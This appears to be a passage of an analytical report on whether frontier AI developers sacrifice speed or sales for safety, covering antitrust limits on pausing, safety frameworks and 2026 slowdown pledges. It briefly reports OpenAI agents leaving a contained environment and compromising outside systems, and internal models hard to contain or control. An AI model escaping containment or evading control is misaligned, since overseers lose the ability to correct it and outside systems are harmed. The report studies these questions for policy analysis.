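Without a common rule, developers could try to agree on their own limits, but US antitrust law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts normally condemn agreements to restrict output, fix prices or divide markets, whatever their benefits. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", which weighs benefits to competition against harm to it. *Coordinated pausing* (Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, 2023) proposed four ways of pausing work after a model fails a safety test, and Felstead compares them.

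| Arrangement | How it works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each developer decides alone, perhaps under public pressure | Low |
| Pausing agreement | Developers sign a contract to pause if any of their models fails | High |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer promises the same auditor that it will pause if its own or a rival's model fails | Substantial, but courts might apply the rule of reason |
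| Legal requirement | A law or regulation orders the pause | None |

An agreement among developers to sell only services would probably face the same antitrust objection as an agreement to pause, because it would keep a product off the market. Developers would also risk antitrust suits if one promised to sell only medical AI and another only legal AI, or if they agreed on a minimum price to fund safety research. A good motive wouldn't necessarily protect them, and neither would a friendly government, since rivals and customers can also sue.

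The effect depends on how worried the developers are. In the two-developer example with *L* at 60, each would hold back if it trusted its rival to do the same. Separate public promises might create enough trust without an illegal agreement. With *L* at 20, each would gain by breaking such a promise, so they would need a binding contract, which is the arrangement with the highest legal risk.

A developer can pause alone, but Anthropic warned investors that doing so could delay revenue and let competitors pull ahead. Developers can also cooperate on safety without limiting what they sell, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025 when each tested the other's public models. Felstead argues that fear of an antitrust case may discourage even useful cooperation, and Anthropic has asked regulators for clearer guidance.

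### What customers pay for

Some business customers have a strong reason to want oversight. In September 2026, Anthropic launched a version of Claude for financial advisers, with Charles Schwab among its early partners. Anthropic says people must still review and approve investment recommendations, messages to clients and compliance decisions. Almazora reports that it also recommends its Enterprise plan, whose audit logs help advisers keep records. Advisers who need those logs may be willing to pay for them.

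This is evidence that Anthropic expects demand for oversight, but it doesn't show how much extra advisers pay for oversight or how many would leave without it. Speed is also part of the appeal. The chief executive of Flourish, a financial technology company that connects its software to Claude, promotes the connection by saying advisers can act on what they find "in a fraction of the time".

The evidence that customers reward autonomy is stronger. Revenue from coding agents has grown quickly, and many Claude Code users switched off manual approval before Anthropic made automated checks the default. A spokesperson for the insurer Beazley says that companies want broad cyber policies to include AI risks. Such cover would let them keep using agents while an insurer pays part of any loss.

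Customer demand is the pressure most likely to change a product today, because a developer that doesn't meet a buyer's requirements can lose the sale immediately. In regulated work, that risk is enough to justify logs, limited permissions and human approval. Customer demand can also favour a service over a general agent when the job has clear limits, as with OpenAI's Presence. But it isn't strong enough to make a frontier developer give up general agents, which other customers want.

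Liability may become stronger if courts start to award large damages for agents' actions. OpenAI's annualized revenue rose by about $30 billion between 2025 and October 2026. If a third of that increase came from agents and a fifth of that third was profit, agents added about $2 billion a year in profit. To cancel that gain, OpenAI would have to pay more than two awards the size of Meta's every year for its agents' actions.

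Liability, regulation and customers put the least pressure on a developer when it uses an agent only for its own research. No customer can demand limits on that agent, and product liability generally applies only to products that someone has sold. Negligence law and SB 53 still apply, but the developer's main incentive to choose a safer design is its own concern about the risk.

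## When have developers given up speed or sales for safety?

Since 2019, developers have delayed or restricted several major models and given safety as a reason. Most of these delays lasted less than a year. Google was cautious with chatbots for longer, but concern about its reputation was at least as important a reason as safety.

### GPT-2 and Google's chatbots

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any passage of text, but withheld the full version because it feared that people would use the model for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released a small version immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. By then, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and two researchers from Brown University had already published their own copy of the model.

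OpenAI gave up little by delaying the release for nine months, since it had no products to sell in 2019 and the announcement attracted so much attention that some researchers suspected a publicity stunt. Safety was probably still the main motive, because OpenAI used the time to study misuse with outside partners.

A less public delay may have put more money at risk. Before OpenAI began training GPT-3, a safety team there led by Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, worried that the model might reach the level of AGI. The team's concern held up Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI for months, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese version of an article in The Information. OpenAI still took the money, trained GPT-3 and began selling access to it in 2020.

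Google held back its chatbots for longer. Its engineers Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer helped build Meena, which Google described in January 2020, and its successor, LaMDA. Google didn't let the public use either, apart from a limited trial of LaMDA that began in August 2022. De Freitas and Shazeer left in 2021 and founded a chatbot company, Character.AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, less than ten weeks later.

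Google had worried about false and offensive answers, but it also had commercial reasons for caution. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, its head of AI research, Jeff Dean, told staff that wrong answers were a greater risk to Google's reputation than to a start-up's. Chatbots also cost more to run than ordinary searches and could take attention away from search advertising. The fear for its reputation was reasonable, since Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day when an advertisement showed Bard making a mistake about a space telescope.

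By waiting to release a chatbot, Google let OpenAI define the market, and in 2024 it reportedly paid $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and bring back the company's co-founder, Noam Shazeer. Google had still not solved the problem of false answers when it hurriedly announced Bard, ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, which suggests that OpenAI's success ended Google's caution.

OpenAI was under less pressure when it finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. It spent about six months making the model safer and released it in March 2023. Some of that work also made GPT-4 a better product, so not all of that time counts as a sacrifice.

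### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because it was so good at breaking into software. Anthropic said in the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, its account of the model's abilities and risks, that it would not make the model generally available but would let a small group of partners use it for cyber defence. *Overview*, a summary of the system card, reports that the model succeeded 84% of the time on a test of exploiting flaws in the Firefox web browser, compared with 15% for Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.6. The model found 271 previously unknown flaws in Firefox, according to 虎嗅网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫代：AI指数级增长中的安全红线与文明契约* (2026), a Chinese summary of an interview with Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei.

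The restriction on models of this class lasted about two months. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, with the abilities of a Mythos-class model but new safeguards. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that Fable 5 sends questions about cybersecurity and biology to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic also released a version without some of these safeguards, again under the name Mythos.

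Amodei counts the delay as four months because Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," he wrote in October, as quoted by Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*. Four months probably overstates the delay, since developers normally test a model for some time before release, whatever its dangers.

Anthropic hasn't published an estimate of the lost sales, but its revenue allows a rough one. In May it announced annualized revenue of $47 billion, or about $3.9 billion a month. If an earlier release would have raised that by 10%, a two-month delay cost about $0.8 billion and a four-month delay about $1.6 billion. Anthropic's revenue was growing so quickly that, even after losing that much, the company could still sell far more than it had the previous year.

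The delay gave defenders time to repair software before attackers had similar help. Constantin reports that by October, Anthropic considered the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly as good as Mythos at exploiting software flaws. The partners therefore had a head start of about six months, which is enough time to fix many flaws. One company's restraint couldn't have kept the capability from attackers permanently.

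Safety seems to have been the main motive for restricting the model, though doing so also advertised how powerful it was. Outsiders can't easily tell a delay for safety from one caused by a shortage of computing power, like the delay of OpenAI's dots.

### The cryptography findings

In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic restricted access to research findings rather than to a model. They had found weaknesses in cryptography and told the US government about them. The National Security Agency then asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, The New York Times reported.

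The companies replied on December 5 in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They wrote that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause, and they said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

A developer gives up little by keeping an attack secret in this case, because it couldn't sell an unpublished attack to ordinary customers. The new safeguards may turn away some security researchers. Pausing would have meant giving up more, since a rival could have used the time to get ahead in a field where AI was improving rapidly.

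The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries of weaknesses will stay inside one country or a few companies. Her argument is strong if other researchers are close to finding the same weaknesses, but if they are years away, a pause would be safer, because each discovery creates a secret that somebody could steal. The companies know more than outsiders about how hard the discoveries were, but they have a commercial interest in continuing.

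### Amodei's claim

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" to follow its mission. As evidence, he links to an October post that lists nine decisions from the previous year. He wrote it in reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had questioned whether Anthropic was living up to its principles.

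Four of the nine decisions directly affected what Anthropic could sell. It delayed Mythos, refused to sell to companies controlled from China, and made its biological safeguards so strict that rivals sometimes use them as a selling point against it. It also quarrelled with the US Department of Defense because it would not let its models be used for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Officials threatened to label the company a supply chain risk, which Semafor said could devastate its finances.

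The other five examples Amodei lists are weaker evidence. They are Anthropic's support for California's SB 53, its support for controls on chip exports, an essay on AI policy, the company's detailed safety reports, and a gift of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. Some were expensive or politically risky, but none delayed a model or made it less useful to customers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that the nine decisions had substantial costs. He also thinks other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic's decision in several cases, sometimes in ways the public couldn't see. Anthropic also lost some sales involuntarily. 凤凰网's article mentions limits that the US Department of Commerce placed on Anthropic's most advanced models, and Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down*, writes that the government had Fable 5 pulled in June.

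The best evidence for Amodei's claim may be Anthropic's decision to use the first version of Claude, trained in 2022, for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Anthropic didn't release Claude until March 2023. An earlier launch might have won Anthropic some of the public attention that went to OpenAI, although Anthropic was a small company and could have struggled to serve millions of users.

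Restraint can also bring benefits that make up for lost speed or sales. Amodei says many recruits join Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose in November when it postponed its next model. These benefits make each decision less of a sacrifice, but they also make restraint easier to sustain.

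Amodei's claim is therefore partly right. Anthropic has given up some of its lead and probably some revenue, though nobody outside the company can say how much. It has not held back in the areas Calvin criticized. He cited $500 billion in computing deals, heavy spending on using AI to speed up research, and Anthropic's own figure that Claude now "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks. Amodei called these ordinary business. Most of Anthropic's product sacrifices limit what outsiders can do with its models, whereas Calvin's examples concern the agents it uses itself.

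### What would stop a project

A safety framework written in advance should make a developer's restraint depend less on an executive's judgment at the time. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve developers that had published one.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would stop a project | No release at a "High" capability level, and no unprotected development at a "Critical" one, until safeguards are sufficient | For the most capable models, inadequate safety, but only if Anthropic has a clear lead or all its close rivals have strong safeguards | No general release at a critical capability level without internal approval |
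| Who decides | Management, advised by an internal safety group | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, and sometimes the board and a trust | Google DeepMind's own governance bodies |
| If a rival goes ahead without safeguards | OpenAI may relax its requirements, on four conditions | Anthropic has no duty to delay, but may choose to | Some safeguards may depend on whether rivals adopt them (2025 wording) |

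None of the three developers promises to build services instead of agents. They mainly check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, carry out a serious cyberattack or speed up AI research, and whether it might escape control. A general agent with strong enough safeguards could pass these checks. Anthropic plans for "large-scale, fully autonomous research" by its internal models, which it promises to cover in its public risk reports.

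OpenAI's rules come from its *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but management makes the final decision, as The Decoder notes. OpenAI has since written a separate document for legal compliance, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, where OpenAI says it will keep using the Preparedness Framework for the most serious risks. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, argues that the framework isn't much of a commitment, partly because OpenAI had not yet worked out what it would do about Critical capabilities.

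*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the framework's April 2026 version, similarly criticizes reliance on internal judgment. Google DeepMind also promises to inform governments if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, according to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*. But the company itself decides whether a model poses such a risk.

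### The clauses on rivals

In 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that allows it to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* to first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the rival.

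Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause soon after it appeared. The public acknowledgment is valuable, because a silent change would leave other developers guessing. The condition on overall risk is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI could argue that its own agent adds little risk if a dangerous one already exists. Staying more protective than a rival is also easy if the rival has almost no safeguards.

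Anthropic changed its safety promise in several steps. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state recklessly scaling up AI.

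Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. But a footnote widened the exception by allowing Anthropic to lower its requirements if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections, because Anthropic would then be adding only a little to the risk. If it did so, it would have to admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to act.

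In February 2026, Anthropic removed the general promise to pause from version 3.0 of its policy. The current text, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It explains that if a careful developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

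The two remaining promises to delay both concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost, or that have probably helped to double the pace of AI progress in a way that seems likely to accelerate further. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, so the company may be close to this threshold.

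Anthropic promises to delay such a model until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained, as long as it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It also promises to delay if every competitor with such a model can make that case and Anthropic has not yet matched their precautions. This is how a cautious developer would behave in an assurance game.

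Neither promise applies if Anthropic is only slightly ahead, or if even one close competitor has weak safeguards. When several developers are competing, at least one of these conditions will probably hold most of the time. A developer that wanted Anthropic to slow down would have to convince it that every relevant competitor was careful, including companies that publish little about their safety work.

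Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Anthropic could answer that a promise it expected to abandon under pressure would have misled people. It also clarified in April that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, but any company has that freedom, so the clarification adds no commitment. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which careful developers pause while reckless ones continue, had not yet arisen, so it withdrew the promise before having to find out what it would lose by keeping it.

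Anthropic's new policy requires wider approval when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the danger that rivals already pose. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can't approve it on their own. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint and remove most of the directors, must also agree. OpenAI's four conditions include no comparable vote.

So far, safety frameworks have mostly changed how developers release a product. In May 2025, Anthropic activated stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 and launched it the same day. OpenAI did much the same that July with ChatGPT agent, which it treated as High risk in biology. Anthropic activated another part of its policy in November 2026, according to a Financial Times report cited in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). According to *Overview*,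 Anthropic's framework did not require the most costly recent delay, that of Mythos. Anthropic's executives were willing to do more than their written policy required, but other executives might do less.

### Technologies that other industries left alone

Katja Grace, who led the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, lists valuable technologies outside AI that people have slowed or barely pursued because of caution or ethics. Her examples, in the 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*, include human cloning, genetic engineering of babies, nuclear power, geoengineering and some medical research. She concludes that such restraint is common, and that AI developers are wrong to treat progress as unstoppable.

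Restraint doesn't always require a treaty. Few countries have pursued genetic enhancement of children, although it might give them an economic advantage. When the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls, other scientists condemned him and a Chinese court later sent him to prison.

They also show that caution can do harm. Grace notes that the US Food and Drug Administration barred human trials of vaccines against group A streptococcus from the 1970s until the 2000s, while the bacteria killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. The ban prevented people from finding out whether a vaccine would have worked.

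One objection is that these industries had weaker rewards or stronger regulators than AI. Few people would pay for a cloned child, and most would-be parents who need medical help can use ordinary fertility treatment. In the earlier formula, *S* is nearly as large as *A*, so even a small risk is enough to stop the project. A fertility clinic that refuses to clone people also doesn't fall behind in the rest of its business. Nuclear power is worth much more, but a company can't build a reactor without a licence. No frontier developer in the United States needs a comparable licence to train an agent, and each fears losing customers and research progress if it waits.

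Genetic engineering is a closer comparison because the rewards were large. In July 1974, a group of prominent biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and researchers generally complied. In February 1975, scientists at a conference at Asilomar in California replaced most of the pause with safety rules. Genentech, one of the first companies to sell the technology, started a year later. The scientists had delayed their experiments by several months, mostly before anyone had investors to satisfy. Like Anthropic with Mythos, they held back until they had safeguards and then continued.

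The objection weakens Grace's comparison but supports part of her conclusion. If other industries held back because they had stronger regulators, stronger regulation might make AI developers hold back too. Better AI services would also help, because they would make agents more like human cloning, a risky way to get something people can mostly get already.

### Services or guarded agents

No frontier developer is known to have given up general agents and sold only services for the sake of safety. Google came closest before the release of OpenAI's ChatGPT, when it used language models to improve bounded services such as search and translation but kept its general chatbots from the public. But a chatbot that only talks isn't a general agent, and Google also had a commercial reason to withhold its chatbots, which was to protect its search business. It changed course within weeks of ChatGPT becoming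 popular.

Anthropic's refusal to support fully autonomous weapons is the clearest case of a developer turning down money because an AI would act without human approval. But Anthropic restricted only that use and kept selling the same models as agents for other work. It also made Mythos safer to sell without limiting its ability to act as an agent. Fable 5, the first public Mythos-class model, could work autonomously for longer than any earlier Claude model, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026).

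OpenAI sells a bounded service, Presence, but it also sells dots and uses approval rules to limit what they do. LawZero is deliberately developing a system without goals, but it has never had an agent business to give up.

The public record may be missing some cases. A company that dropped an agent project early would have little reason to announce it, whereas a dramatic delay brings attention and sometimes goodwill. These unannounced decisions could have prevented real harm. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can't have decided to stay out of agents altogether, because all three sell agent products and keep making them more capable.

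## Did the alarm of 2026 change what the leading companies built?

In the second half of 2026, leaders and staff of these companies warned publicly that AI was improving too fast to keep safe. Those six months are the closest thing we have to a test of whether concern deters developers, because concern rose sharply and the companies announced much of what they did about it. It is still a poor test by scientific standards. There was no comparison group of AI developers unaffected by the alarm, and work on most of the autumn's models had probably started before the alarm began.

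### How worried they were

Some chief executives gave high estimates of the danger well before 2026. In a 2023 podcast interview, Amodei gave a 10% to 25% chance that something would go catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization. At an Axios event in September 2025, he put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, said in March 2024 that AI had a 10% or 20% chance of ending humanity. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind declined to give a number in July 2025, but called the risk non-zero. Altman has mostly avoided numbers too, but he, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023 saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

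These figures are hard to compare, since things can go very badly without humanity going extinct. They also describe AI as a whole, whereas a developer deciding whether to build an agent needs to know the risk from its own agent. Someone who believes that the world faces a 25% risk can also believe that their own company lowers it, and so see the high estimate as a reason to build. Amodei takes roughly this view in his November essay, arguing that a careful company at the frontier could make the overall risk lower than it would be without that company.

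In July, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI capabilities might soon accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Many of them were senior, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Boaz Barak, who once called language models intelligence forklifts, signed as an OpenAI employee.

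The signers' request was milder than their warning. They asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI research, in case the world needed them. They did not ask any company to slow down, and they wrote that competition made it hard for any company or country to do so alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, signed partly to establish common knowledge that coordination might become necessary, which is useful in an assurance game.

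That summer, OpenAI agents left a contained environment and compromised outside systems, and the company paused parts of its frontier development.

The warnings became blunter in September. On September 6, Pachocki wrote that no developer had solved alignment (getting an AI's goals and behaviour to match what people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Two days later, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving because OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives" (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

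A person's risk estimate is a poor guide to what they will do. Coxon and Hubinger both thought the danger was extreme, but Coxon resigned, while Hubinger stayed at a company he believed was "trying its best".

Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that by late November, many employees of the two companies no longer believed their employers could safely release their strongest internal models. Her sources said these models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

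Mills had more than two dozen sources, which is a lot for a news report but few compared with the two companies' thousands of employees. Worried people are also more likely than others to call a reporter. Her article is good evidence that some people close to the models were seriously concerned, but not of how many were.

Employees were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would stop criminals from misusing a model, but the company could still use it as an agent in its own research, where customers and courts have the least influence. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

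### The call to slow down

In June, Anthropic suggested a "global coordination mechanism" for slowing or pausing AI, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers had to start making their models more capable at a slower rate.

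Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was OpenAI's incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of more capable agents with similar faults could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

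He also explained why he had not supported a pause in 2023. The models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying them for longer would have taught researchers little about alignment. He thought current models were far more informative, and that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. This argument fits the earlier models of delay, in which waiting is valuable only if people learn something in the meantime.

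His plan had three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law made agreements difficult. Finally, the democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

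Other leaders agreed surprisingly quickly. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei published at 10 a.m. Washington time that Saturday, and that Musk wrote about an hour later that "Dario is right". It also reports that Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that developers needed to pace the frontier, and that Hassabis called the direction correct at 7 p.m. but said the details needed work. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also agreed within hours, but Jensen Huang of the chip maker NVIDIA dissented.

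The endorsements were very easy to make, and we can't tell from them whether the companies were in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. A developer in either game would call for everybody to slow down. In an assurance game it would do so because it would gladly slow down too, while in a prisoner's dilemma it would do so because it gains when its rivals slow down, and it might then keep going itself.

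### Why they did not stop

None of the four leaders proposed stopping. In his November essay, Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

China limits how far Amodei's plan can go. He wrote in September that Chinese projects would pull ahead if American companies slowed down by more than their lead over China. According to Parekh, he later said that lead was rarely more than 6 to 12 months. But he had also said that researchers needed an extra year or two. By his figures, the democracies could safely slow down by about a year at most, which is the least time he said researchers needed. A longer delay would require China's cooperation or a larger lead, which may be why he also wants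 tighter controls on chip exports to China.

The US government was even less willing to consider a pause. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't, and that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead.

Amodei has mostly medical benefits in mind. He writes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Like Jones's and Bostrom's calculations, his argument against pausing is based on the lives AI could save and doesn't address whether safer AI services could deliver the same cures.

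The belief that developers can make the risk small is the most important of the three reasons. Amodei thinks the chance of disaster depends on how carefully a company trains, inspects and restrains its models, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll, and that good choices can make it "very small". If he is right, a high estimate for the industry needn't deter a careful company. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. He adds that Amodei has to believe it, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy.

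That strategy is a "race to the top", in which Anthropic adopts good safety practices and its rivals copy them to attract staff and customers. Amodei admits that it works best for a company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz answers that a company can also set an example from second place. Amodei accepts this in a footnote, but says the example would be less powerful. The case for staying at the frontier depends on how much influence a company would lose by falling back a few months, and neither offers a way to measure that.

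### A postponed listing, evaluators and an accord

OpenAI gave up a 2026 stock market listing almost immediately. Altman told Fortune, in an interview published on the same day as Amodei's essay, that the company had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. A listing would have raised a great deal of money and given shareholders more power to demand fast growth, so postponing it may make later restraint easier, but it doesn't slow the development of any model. By the end of September, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

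Anthropic went ahead with its own listing on November 19. It raised $81 billion, the most any company has ever raised by going public, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic's leader had made the strongest call for a slowdown, but the company now has new shareholders, who will expect it to grow.

The embedded evaluators are a more direct result of the September essay. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to its own employees', as it explained in *An update on independent evaluators*. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering four organizations, including METR and Apollo Research, as it described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI can also redact confidential information and can ask the evaluators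 to delay publication.

Evaluators don't slow a developer down by themselves. Amodei starts with them because, he argues, nobody will trust a promise to go slower unless outsiders can check it. Fudenberg and Koh's result on secrecy supports him and implies that access to unreleased models is especially valuable. But evaluators' reports will reassure a rival only if the developer leaves the relevant evidence in, and Anthropic removed much of it from METR's first major report on the company's research.

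On September 29, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Basu, the one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside assessments and supervision by an independent board. President Trump called it "morally binding". *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) points out that the accord creates no legal duties, although it mentions possible future laws. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

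The accord covers how companies supervise their AI, and Basu summarizes its terms as companies pressing ahead while policing themselves. On the same day, OpenAI launched dots, its always-on agents, which are closer to general agents than anything it had sold before. Altman had endorsed a slower pace 17 days earlier. The launch suggests that OpenAI had not become more reluctant to build general agents, since it had an obvious opportunity to hold dots back. Altman could reasonably say, though, that dots have approval rules and that pacing applies to the underlying models, not to products.

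### What Anthropic gave up in November

Anthropic's most substantial steps came on November 30, when Amodei published his second essay. He proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a limit on recursive self-improvement, and safety conditions for training more capable models. He also described steps Anthropic was already taking, which Parekh says he presents as experiments, not permanent commitments.

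| Step | What Anthropic holds back | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait after training a model that advances the frontier | Use of that model in research to make future models more capable | Safety and security work with the new model, and capability research with older ones |
| Delay of at least six weeks, from November to January | Pretraining of the next model | Other research, and sales of current models |
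| Pause in general releases | New frontier models, until the filters that detect misuse improve | Internal use, and sales of current models |
| Transfer of staff | Dozens of technical staff already moved from capability teams, and more than 100 others moving | The work of everyone who remains on those teams |

The 14-day wait is the first of these limits to apply to a developer's own research agents. It is also much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends for everyone (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026).

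At the present pace, the wait slows Anthropic very little. Suppose a new model lets researchers work 20% faster than the previous one. They could do two weeks of work with the old model in 11.7 days with the new one, so Anthropic loses just over two days of progress by waiting two weeks. Even if the new model doubled their speed, Anthropic would lose only seven days.

The wait would matter more if AI began to build its successors very quickly. A 14-day wait after each new model would allow up to 26 generations a year, while a 90-day wait would allow only four. If each generation were much more capable than the last, 26 would be far too many for anyone to study properly. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time, and that even a short one stops a new model from starting on its successor immediately. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to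 pace the frontier*, scathingly compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. If AI needed six more generations to reach a dangerous level, as he supposes for the sake of argument, the six 14-day waits would add up to 12 weeks.

The delay to pretraining is a bigger sacrifice. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, six weeks would be half of it. Anthropic probably loses less than six weeks of progress, because its researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait, and the January model may be better as a result. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) points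 out that current customers lose nothing.

Anthropic also had commercial reasons for some of this. It wanted the time partly to protect its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A thief who copied them could run the model without paying for its development. Anthropic also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. This work makes a catastrophe less likely, but it would be worth doing even for a company that cared only about money.

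Moving staff is harder to explain as self-interest. Parekh says several of the capability teams' most senior people are moving, and good researchers are among a frontier developer's scarcest resources. Outsiders don't know how large the teams were, so they can't say how much the transfers will slow the next model. The transfers are still a better sign of real concern than an essay, because Anthropic can't keep the same researchers on capability work as well.

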